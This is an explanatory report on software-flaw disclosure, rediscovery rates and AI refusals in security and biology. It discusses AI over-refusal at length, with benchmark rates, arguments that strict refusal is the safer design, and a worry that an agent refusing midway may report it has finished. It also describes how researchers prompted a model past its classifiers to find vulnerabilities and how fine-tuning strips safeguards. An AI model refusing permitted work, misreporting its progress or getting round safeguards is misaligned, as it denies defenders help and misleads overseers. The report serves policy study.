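Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* tested whether software becomes more secure with age by studying seven and a half years and fifteen versions of the OpenBSD operating system. It separated the original code from later additions, because new code brings new flaws and can hide an improvement in the old. The original code contained 62% of the reported flaws, and people reported flaws in it less often over time. The decline was slow, though, and OpenBSD's developers are known for checking their code unusually carefully. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou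 and colleagues, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code.

So the supply of undiscovered flaws can shrink, at least in some programs, but it is much larger than many people thought. Lbath and colleagues found that, where the age of the code was known, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in the summer and autumn of 2026 as in 2025. They found no sign so far that the supply was running out. For most software, the case for looking for flaws therefore still depends heavily on whether attackers would have found the same ones.

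### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017, before AI models could find many serious flaws, disagree about how often different people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) uses data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for zero-days, which are flaws with no public patch. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the study's figure for the first 90 days at less than 1%. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though about a quarter lasted less than a year and a half.

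Herr and colleagues studied 2,679 flaws that people had reported to the makers of four products, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many had a second, independent finder:

| Product | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
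| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are corrected from the first version of the paper, which gave higher rates that The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15% to 20% a year. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explain that the first version counted duplicates generated by Google's own testing software. They had also applied their rates to the NSA's secret flaws, and they now call that exercise a thought experiment at best.

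The remaining gap between the studies is partly due to what they counted. Ablon and Bogart's flaws came from people who wanted working attacks, and such flaws are probably harder to find than the average flaw reported to a browser maker. They also counted a flaw as found again only if it became public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted two private reports to the maker. Neither method detects an attacker who finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Herr and colleagues could also observe duplicates only until the patch came out, since people then have little reason to report the flaw again, so their count misses anyone who would have found it later.

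A researcher who finds a new browser flaw should therefore give more weight to the higher figures. An intelligence agency might have reason to prefer the lower ones, but nobody outside the agency knows how closely its flaws resemble those in Ablon and Bogart's sample.

### Flaws that governments keep

Intelligence agencies use flaws to break into other countries' computers, and they lose this ability if they tell the maker. The US government decides which flaws to keep secret through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying or law enforcement against the danger of leaving the public exposed. The chance of rediscovery is an important part of that judgment, because keeping a flaw secret puts the public at little risk if hardly anyone else will find it.

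EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, shows what this reasoning can miss. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of it. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May someone used it in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In June an attack called NotPetya used the exploit again, along with other methods, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

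The flaw leaked because someone obtained the NSA's own tools. Herr and colleagues note that only one of five serious flaws in the leak had already been found and patched, so a reviewer who considered only the chance of rediscovery might have approved keeping most of them secret. Estimates of the danger must also include the chance of theft, which probably rises with the number of people who use an exploit and how many years they use it.

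Disclosing the flaw earlier wouldn't have protected everyone. WannaCry struck two months after the patch was released and damaged computers whose owners hadn't installed the update. But if the patch had been released years earlier, more people would have had it by then, and fewer computers would have been vulnerable. The NSA could reply that the intelligence it gathered was worth the risk, but outsiders can't check this because the agency keeps the benefits secret too.

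### Duties to report

Some governments now require product makers to tell them about flaws. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The duty took effect on 11 September 2026, as scheduled (*Policy Pulse*, May 2026). It covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so a maker can still fix an unexploited flaw without telling any government.

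China's rules, in force since September 2021, go much further. A maker has to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Researchers generally may not publish details before a patch is available, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. In 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after an engineer there reported Log4Shell, a very serious flaw, to the developers of the affected program and the company didn't promptly tell the ministry.

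Both laws give officials early information they can use to warn other defenders, but they also create a collection of unpatched flaws that a spy could steal or the government might use. That danger is greater in China's system, because it collects flaws before any attacker is known to have them, and some Western researchers suspect that the ministry passes reports to the intelligence services.

### What faster search changes

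The 90-day convention made sense when few people were likely to find the same flaw in that time. If a share r of flaws is rediscovered each year and the rate is constant, the chance that somebody else finds a particular flaw within T days is

1 − (1 − r)^(T/365).

At a rediscovery rate of 15% a year, slightly above the overall figure from Herr and colleagues, a flaw kept secret for 90 days has about a 4% chance of being found by someone else. At 90% a year, the chance is about 43%. The table also gives the average number of days that another finder knows about the flaw before the secrecy period ends, counting cases with no other finder as zero.

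| Days kept secret | Chance at 15% a year | Average days known | Chance at 90% a year | Average days known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3% | 0.2 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 60 | 2.6% | 0.8 | 32% | 10 |
| 90 | 3.9% | 1.8 | 43% | 21 |

At the old rate, it hardly mattered whether a maker took 30 days or 90 to fix a flaw. At the new rate, a 90-day fix leaves users exposed to another finder for 21 days on average, while full disclosure left them exposed to everyone for 20. A faster fix reduces both the chance of rediscovery and the time a second finder has to use the flaw, so cutting the period from 60 days to 30 removes nearly three-quarters of the exposure.

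The calculation treats everyone else who finds the flaw as an attacker, though many are researchers who will report it too. It also assumes a constant rate of rediscovery, but real rediscovery is faster early on. At a constant rate, Chrome's 10.8% a year would imply under 3% after three months, but Herr and colleagues found 9.5%. For Android, a constant rate would imply about 6%, but they found 20.2%. So even before AI, the early risk for popular software may have been three times as high as this formula gives.

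The rate of 90% is also only an illustration, but some developers report rates of duplicates that would have looked extraordinary in 2017. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimates that perhaps a third of its valid security flaws are reported by more than one person. If all those duplicates arrived within 90 days and the rate stayed constant, about 81% of flaws would be reported again within a year. In one case, a researcher had agreed a five-day delay with the makers of several versions of Linux so they could prepare patches together. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, other people independently found and published the same type of flaw within hours, before any of the makers had a patch ready.

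The experimental evidence is more mixed. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (May 2026) gave public models the files containing six flaws associated with Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. The best, GPT-5.5, found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. *HoF-Bench* (July 2026) reported that models could rediscover most of a set of real flaws that an AI system had found, though no single run found most of them. Repeating the search helped, and so did dividing the runs among different models, because each model misses different flaws. Both tests directed the models to particular files, which made the task easier than searching a whole program. But thousands of people running different models on the same popular program are in effect doing the kind of repeated search that worked best in *HoF-Bench*.

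AI models have also made it easier to work out an attack from a patch. Lbath and colleagues describe demonstrations in which Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits within hours of a public patch, and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases from public information alone. Bagnall concludes that software makers who share code need to release their patches at the same time, even if there is less point in keeping the flaw itself secret, because otherwise the first to patch exposes the customers of all the others.

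It's less clear that attackers are making much use of this. The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, but Lbath and colleagues, using the US government's list of exploited flaws, found no clear change in how soon attacks followed. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports a count by the security company VulnCheck in which the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80. The two findings are compatible because Lbath and colleagues looked only at flaws that reached the list within 90 days, for which the median was already 2 to 5 days. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws traced to AI-assisted discovery, about the usual proportion.

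### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026 two of the organisations that report the most AI-found flaws shortened their deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero will publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, and will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team no longer allows up to 30 extra days for users to install a patch, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so continued silence gives users a false sense of security. It allows few exceptions, partly because it now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, and can't negotiate over each one.

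Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Anthropic says it is seeing more flaws independently rediscovered as models improve. It will wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before sharing full technical details, and will agree to longer timelines for systems that nobody can update quickly, such as critical infrastructure.

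The policies differ on whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a minor one. That is reasonable, but it leaves out that attackers can do more harm with a severe flaw, so there is more to gain from fixing severe flaws first. Anthropic's shorter deadline for them makes sense if makers can meet it, but if they can't, the most dangerous flaws will be published soonest.

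The makers Project Zero consulted similarly warned that an abrupt change would give attackers unpatched flaws, that makers would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones with no deadline, and that some makers might give up trying. The earlier figures suggest how much depends on whether makers speed up. If rediscovery runs at 90% a year and a maker normally needs 60 days to fix a flaw, another finder knows the flaw for an average of 10 days before the fix under a 90-day deadline. Under a 30-day deadline, a maker that speeds up enough cuts this to 2.7 days, but one that still takes 60 leaves the flaw public and unpatched for the last 30, which raises average exposure to nearly 33 days. The shorter deadline therefore reduces average exposure only if about three-quarters of makers meet it. The true threshold is probably higher, because a flaw is more dangerous when everybody knows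 it than when one other person does.

Large companies may well meet a shorter deadline. Chrome's developers took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, and in 2026 they took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports credited an AI system. Volunteers who maintain free software are in a much weaker position. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that various programmes sent them in bulk, and by May 2026 software makers had patched just 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported through Project Glasswing. Threatening to publish does little to speed up someone who is already working as fast as they can. In its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic promises to send reports at a pace maintainers can absorb and to include suggested fixes where possible. This will probably help volunteers more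 than a shorter deadline would. Anthropic had also let some severe flaws pass its old 90-day limit without publishing them, and in November it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

### A case from biology

Coordinated disclosure can work outside computer security when people can repair the weakness. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check orders for anything dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) showed that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software often missed.

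The team, led from Microsoft, began the work in 2023 and borrowed its procedure from computer security. It confidentially told the developers of screening software and a limited group of biosecurity specialists and officials about the weakness, and worked with the developers on patches. It then retested the software and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. The patched tools caught on average about 97% of the altered versions that the team thought most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it's uncertain how many of the designs would have been dangerous. The team left the most sensitive data and code out of the paper, but researchers can request them from a non-profit organisation that vets applicants.

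The 2011 bird flu papers revealed a danger that had no comparable fix. In the screening case, a handful of developers could fix the problem for many DNA companies at once, without the public learning the details. The developers also didn't need to be threatened, since they wanted their software to work. But a patch protects people only where DNA companies use the software, and most countries don't legally require them to screen orders at all.

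## What do defenders lose when AI models refuse or never learn dangerous things?

Nobody can patch the human immune system as they would software, so AI developers try to stop their models from helping with biological attacks. They either make a model refuse certain requests or keep the relevant knowledge out of it altogether. They also use refusals to keep models from helping with cyberattacks. Both methods can deprive defenders of help too. Recent tests suggest that most people lose little, but those who do specialised work in security or biology can lose a great deal.

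### Why refusals catch defenders

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) opens with a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer to decide what a vaccine should contain, and someone altering a virus to evade immunity needs it too. As with the question about malware's persistence mechanism, the harm depends on who is asking and why, which a filter that examines only the text cannot determine.

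*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic's safety classifiers block clearly harmful requests about computer security, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a much larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model. When the classifiers block a request, a weaker model answers instead, so a defender loses only the difference in ability between the two models.

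Anthropic gives two reasons for the margin. Classifiers make mistakes, and a stricter threshold lets fewer harmful requests through. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifier. If the requests nearest the boundary are harmless, someone who gets slightly past it gains nothing dangerous.

In an early test of Fable 5, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls that took the model offline for over two weeks. But Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The margin had apparently worked as intended. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique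 more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag routine coding and debugging more often. Programmers therefore lost some help so that Anthropic could block something attackers could easily get elsewhere.

Because attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are legitimate. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest would stop 99 malicious requests and 49,995 legitimate ones, a ratio of about 1 to 505. If it wrongly blocked only 0.5%, it would still stop about 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

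If the developer widened the margin to catch the last malicious request, and the share of legitimate requests wrongly blocked rose from 5% to 10%, it would block another 49,995 legitimate requests to stop one more attacker.

The wrongly blocked requests are also unevenly spread across users. If all of them fall among 100,000 requests about computer security and biology, people in those fields have half their requests wrongly blocked. The rate of false refusals can therefore be low overall but very high for defenders.

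### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

In computer security, Campbell and colleagues measured how often AI models refuse requests from legitimate defenders. They collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt came from an authorised defender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude refused the most, at 19.5%, and Llama the fewest, at 6.6%.

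Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" met refusals 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. The rate also varied a lot with the task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones overall, so defenders would find it hard to avoid refusals by choosing different words. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from features of the prompts, a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning worked well, while attack vocabulary and claims of authority did only slightly better than chance.

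The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts that included such a statement, for example that the student was on the defending team, but only 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements from the prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. One possible explanation is that attackers often claim to be security researchers, so models have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. It is reasonable for a model to give little weight to a claim it can't check, but treating the claim as evidence of bad intent penalises people for being honest. To help authorised users without trusting false claims, a system would have to verify users in some other way.

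These percentages are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for certain phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this method labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. The phrases included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. The models also date from 2024, and the study provides no evidence that refusals affected how well the teams did in the competition. A student whose request is refused can rephrase it or look the answer up. Campbell and colleagues worry more about AI agents that defend systems without supervision, because if the model refuses halfway through a task, the agent may leave a system exposed and report that it has finished.

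### Three tests in biology

Three studies from 2026 measured AI models' refusals in biology. Their estimates of how much legitimate work the models block differ, largely because the studies used different definitions of "harmless."

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, 141 prompts in all. The versions ask for the same kind of work but change the target. One task, for instance, is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin that the US government restricts. Each of 19 models received every prompt five times. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful requests with no defensive purpose, which any careful model should refuse. Results for seven of the models show how differently developers have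 drawn the line:

| Model | Harmless human proteins | Dangerous agents and toxins | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

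A high refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything, so its refusals were almost no guide to which requests were dangerous. Grok 4.20 refused the openly harmful requests just as reliably but answered 97% of the harmless ones.

Which model strikes the best balance depends on one's view of the tasks in the middle column. A protein that binds to a toxin may neutralise it, so some of these "dangerous" tasks are the first step towards an antidote. Someone who wants to protect such work might prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused few of these tasks but gave only partial help with most of them, while someone who would stop all unverified work on dangerous agents might prefer Grok 4.20.

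Refusals of harmless tasks more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Both versions refused every task in the dangerous category, so the stricter policy didn't block any more of them. It might have made the model harder to jailbreak, but the study didn't test this.

Even when the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 83.6% of requests to design enzymes but only 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure. This suggests the filter was reacting to how directly someone could use the answer as well as to alarming names. Restricting directly usable answers is sensible, but vaccine and drug developers need them too.

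*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on longer tasks with attached data. It used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. In one routine task, the agent had to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. In one task with a concealed hazard, the user asked how to produce the protein in an attached file, without mentioning that it was a toxin. Someone who read only the two requests, and not the attached data, would probably find the antivenom request more alarming.

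The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use files and tools. These refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Cautious systems therefore differed from permissive ones mainly in how readily they refused any task, not in how well they recognised danger.

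Most of these refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had examined the data. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%. A filter like this can't recognise a toxin in a file it hasn't analysed. It also stops the model from finding the toxin later, though it is unclear how often the model would have found it.

The researchers deliberately made the test hard for filters by writing the concealed tasks without alarming language, and the routine tasks often contained words like "pathogen". The results show that text filters fail against this kind of disguise, but not that they do worse than chance on ordinary requests. Wintermute and colleagues also don't regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe. They treat a refusal as a sign of how strict a developer is, and point out that scientific journals had published comparable work.

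Other results suggest that models can do better. *ABC-Bench* (2026) included a task worded to hide its purpose, which was to get past the screening of DNA orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. The two Claude models also refused more than half of the attempts at another task, designing DNA fragments, so some of their success may reflect a general readiness to refuse. LatchBio, which helped create *BioSecBench-Refusal*, reports a more encouraging result in *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*. Grok 4.6 did better on that benchmark than any other model the company had tested, mainly because of the model's own judgement and not an input filter.

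In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) found much less refusal of harmless requests. Fifteen experts wrote 542 direct questions, including 398 that models should refuse to answer for ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that they should answer. Most of the 52 models tested answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most cautious models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky questions, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones.

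The harmless questions in *BioTIER* are mostly shorter and more conceptual than the risky ones, whereas the tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* require the kind of analysis a working biologist does. A student who asks how vaccines work will therefore rarely be refused, but someone designing a vaccine may be refused constantly. Anthropic's models are a partial exception. Marshall and colleagues found that these models refuse conceptual questions more often than other developers' models do, so they withhold explanations as well as practical help.

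*BioTIER* also counts some defensive work among the requests to refuse. Of its 398 risky questions, 249 concern catastrophic harm and the other 149 concern legitimate research that someone could exploit. Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should get answers to these 149, but a model that refuses all 398 gets a perfect score, even if many of the people asking the 149 are researchers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 62.9% of the questions about catastrophic harm and 67.3% of those about exploitable research. It came second among the models compared on both counts, and its answers to harmless questions fell only slightly. However, it evidently did not distinguish the more dangerous questions from the rest.

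A model can refuse more risky questions without answering many fewer harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro after a few weeks, its refusals of risky questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate of answering harmless ones had changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusals of risky questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Published refusal rates may therefore be out of date within weeks.

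The results also depend on how researchers measure refusals. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless protein tasks in *RefusalBench*, but fewer than 30% of the risky questions in *BioTIER*. The model may treat protein design as unusually dangerous, or one group may have accessed it through a service with an extra filter. None of the three studies measured how much research the refusals prevented.

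Some researchers say refusals have hindered their work. In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a scientist recounts trying to design part of a vaccine against Lassa fever after the Nigerian government asked researchers for one. ChatGPT and Claude restricted what they would provide. DeepSeek gave much more help, and the scientist now has designs ready to test. The scientist supports safeguards against biological misuse but asks what a refusal achieves if another model answers. This is one person's account, and nobody yet knows whether the designs work. Patrick Boyle, one of the makers of *BioSecBench-Refusal*, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that "my daily experience is one of frustration". He has an interest in looser filters, as a biotechnology executive or researcher would.

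### Models that never learned

A developer can avoid the problem of recognising intent by making sure the model has nothing dangerous to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing certain biology from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They listed terms associated with biological threats and flagged documents containing at least two of them. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a more selective version, a second classifier was applied to some of the flagged documents, and those it labelled harmless were kept. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

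They then tested the models on questions related to biological weapons. Someone who can answer these probably knows some of the relevant science, though the answers aren't instructions for making a weapon. One question is about the mutations that appeared when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals, the subject of the two papers that American advisers tried to censor in 2011. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

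The main advantage of filtering is that it is hard to undo. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it (train it further on text of their choice), and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to remove refusals and similar safeguards. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The researchers saw no drop in performance on unrelated tests from filtering.

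It is less clear what defenders lost. The test of harmless biology covered high-school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlapped too much with the material the filter was meant to remove. Vaccine designers work with that overlapping material. The study therefore shows that filtering needn't make a model worse at history or basic biology, but it doesn't show that a filtered model is still useful to virologists.

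Defenders can recover some of the loss, because a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues included a summary of a relevant paper with a question, the filtered models answered well. A virologist can do the same with papers from a library, and a provider could connect a closed model to a database of sensitive papers that only trusted users can access. Supplying papers this way works best for people who already know which ones they need.

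Attackers can supply papers too. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped models from using the supplied information. But no safeguard they tried stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. They argue that someone who can find the right papers gains little from the model. That may be true when the person needs a single fact, but a model that explains and combines papers could still help a novice a great deal.

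Filtering therefore takes more from novices than from experts, and there may be more experts among defenders than among attackers. However, the evidence covers only small models and factual questions. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the biology that remains, and developers can't remove all of that biology without losing most of the model's value to medicine.

Filtering is also poorly suited to computer security. Dangerous facts about biological viruses appear in a fairly small number of documents, but finding a software flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. A model that couldn't find flaws to exploit would probably be bad at debugging.

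### Removing knowledge afterwards, or marking it

Retraining a large model is expensive, so some researchers have tried to remove knowledge from a finished one by changing its parameters, which is called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues summarise the problems other researchers have found: attackers can often recover the knowledge, the process can damage other abilities, and it is hard to check whether it worked. One explanation for the recovery is that fine-tuning usually hides a capability without removing it, so a little more training on a related task brings it back.

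*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes keeping hazardous knowledge in the model and controlling when the model uses it. The method, called token inoculation, first trains the model on biology text with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The provider never supplies the marker to ordinary users, so the model refuses their hazardous questions.

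Lee and colleagues compared this with two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, and with training the model only to refuse. The table covers one 14-billion-parameter model answering questions without multiple-choice options. "Usable detail" means at least one of three AI judges found practical hazardous information in the answer.

| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous answers with usable detail | Ordinary virology answered correctly | Ordinary virology refused |
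|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Refusal training | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 0% | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Token inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |

The unlearned models almost never refused hazardous questions and usually gave wrong answers instead. The model unlearned with RMU was wrong 91% of the time, compared with 57% for the original model. Some of the wrong answers still contained details an attacker could use. Defenders might also act on a wrong answer without realising that the developer had damaged the model's knowledge, whereas after a refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

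Token inoculation preserved the most correct answers about ordinary virology, so defenders lose less with it than with the other methods. But the model still refused 30% of the ordinary questions, and it revealed slightly more hazardous detail than it did after refusal training.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a model refuses more accurately when it knows more about the danger, by varying the share of correct answers in the hazardous training data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions while answering ordinary ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. This fits the results from *BioSecBench-Refusal*, where recognising a hazard often required working out what a protein does. A model that has never learned what a toxin looks like can't explain how to make one or warn a laboratory that has been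 sent one by mistake.

Token inoculation works only if the provider keeps control of the model. In Lee and colleagues' test, typing the marker into a question didn't unlock the answers and made refusals slightly more common. But anyone with the model's parameters could fine-tune it or insert the marker directly, so the method offers little protection for open-weight models.

This largely reconciles the two papers' opposite recommendations. For an open-weight model, leaving out dangerous knowledge is safer than relying on refusals, because an attacker can train refusals away with much less work than it takes to restore missing knowledge. Even before any such training, the most cautious open-weight model in *BioTIER* refused only 47.1% of the risky questions. A closed model's provider can correct a filter that blocks too much, or lift it for particular users, so it has more reason to keep the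 knowledge in the model and control access to it.

Keeping knowledge out of a closed model's training data may still be right if the knowledge is extremely dangerous and has almost no defensive use. It also limits the harm if someone steals the model's parameters, since the thief can treat it as an open-weight model. But developers have to choose what to filter before training, when they know least about how people will use the model, and restoring the knowledge properly may require more training.

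### The case for caution

People usually defend strict refusals by arguing that a false refusal, unlike a catastrophe, can be corrected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses this argument to explain why the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Attackers can disguise their requests as research because legitimate work can look dangerous. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic accepted many false refusals because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

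A rate of false refusals that is reasonable in biology may be much too high in computer security. The earlier example shows why if we add some invented figures. Suppose each malicious biology request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people, so that stopping one saves one life on average. If each false refusal takes an hour of someone's time, the filter wastes 505 hours per life saved, which is clearly worthwhile. Now suppose the malicious requests come from people who break into companies, and each would cause 100 hours of repair work. The same filter then wastes about five hours for every hour it saves.

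Even in biology, the argument doesn't justify an unlimited margin. In the example, catching the last malicious request required 49,995 more false refusals. If each refusal wastes an hour, that is about 28 years of full-time work lost to save one more life on average. If some of that work would have gone into vaccines, the wider margin could easily cause more deaths than it prevents.

The defence also assumes that a refusal stops someone. In *BioTIER*, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. So a determined person can nearly always find a model that will answer. But Marshall and colleagues checked only whether an answer contained what the user had asked for, not whether it was correct or would help in a laboratory. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant help unavailable anywhere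 else. If so, its refusals protect people even though weaker models answer almost everything. Anthropic could not make the same argument about the Amazon technique, which worked just as well on weaker models.

Some defenders can recover from a false refusal more easily than others. Hugging Face's staff had the hardware and skill to run another model themselves. A small hospital may have neither during a break-in, and may be unable to wait for a better filter. The Lassa researcher could turn to DeepSeek, but the availability of less careful models is a poor justification for strict refusals, because attackers can use those models too.

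In August 2026, about two months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic corrected many of its false refusals by introducing a more precise biology classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months, which would have given biologists no earlier access and kept everyone else waiting too. But the change mostly helped people with questions about health or education. Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their work. A more precise classifier won't help these professionals much, because an attacker could send the same requests.

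## Can defenders be given access while attackers are kept out?

If a provider can't tell from the wording of a request whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, it can check who is asking. If it had verified the students in the cyber defence competition beforehand, it could have answered them and still refused a stranger who sent the same request.

A developer can give defenders access to a model and keep attackers out only while it runs the model on its own computers. In 2022 Toby Shevlane named this arrangement "structured access". People can use the model without downloading it, and the developer controls what they do with it and whether they can modify it.

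Researchers who favour "differential access", deliberately giving defenders more access than attackers, describe three levels of it. A developer can promote a low-risk capability to everyone, manage access to a riskier one by verifying users, or deny the most dangerous capabilities to all but a few. They warn that denying a capability to defenders as well as attackers creates an "offensive overhang", because attackers may still steal it, develop it or find it in an open-weight model.

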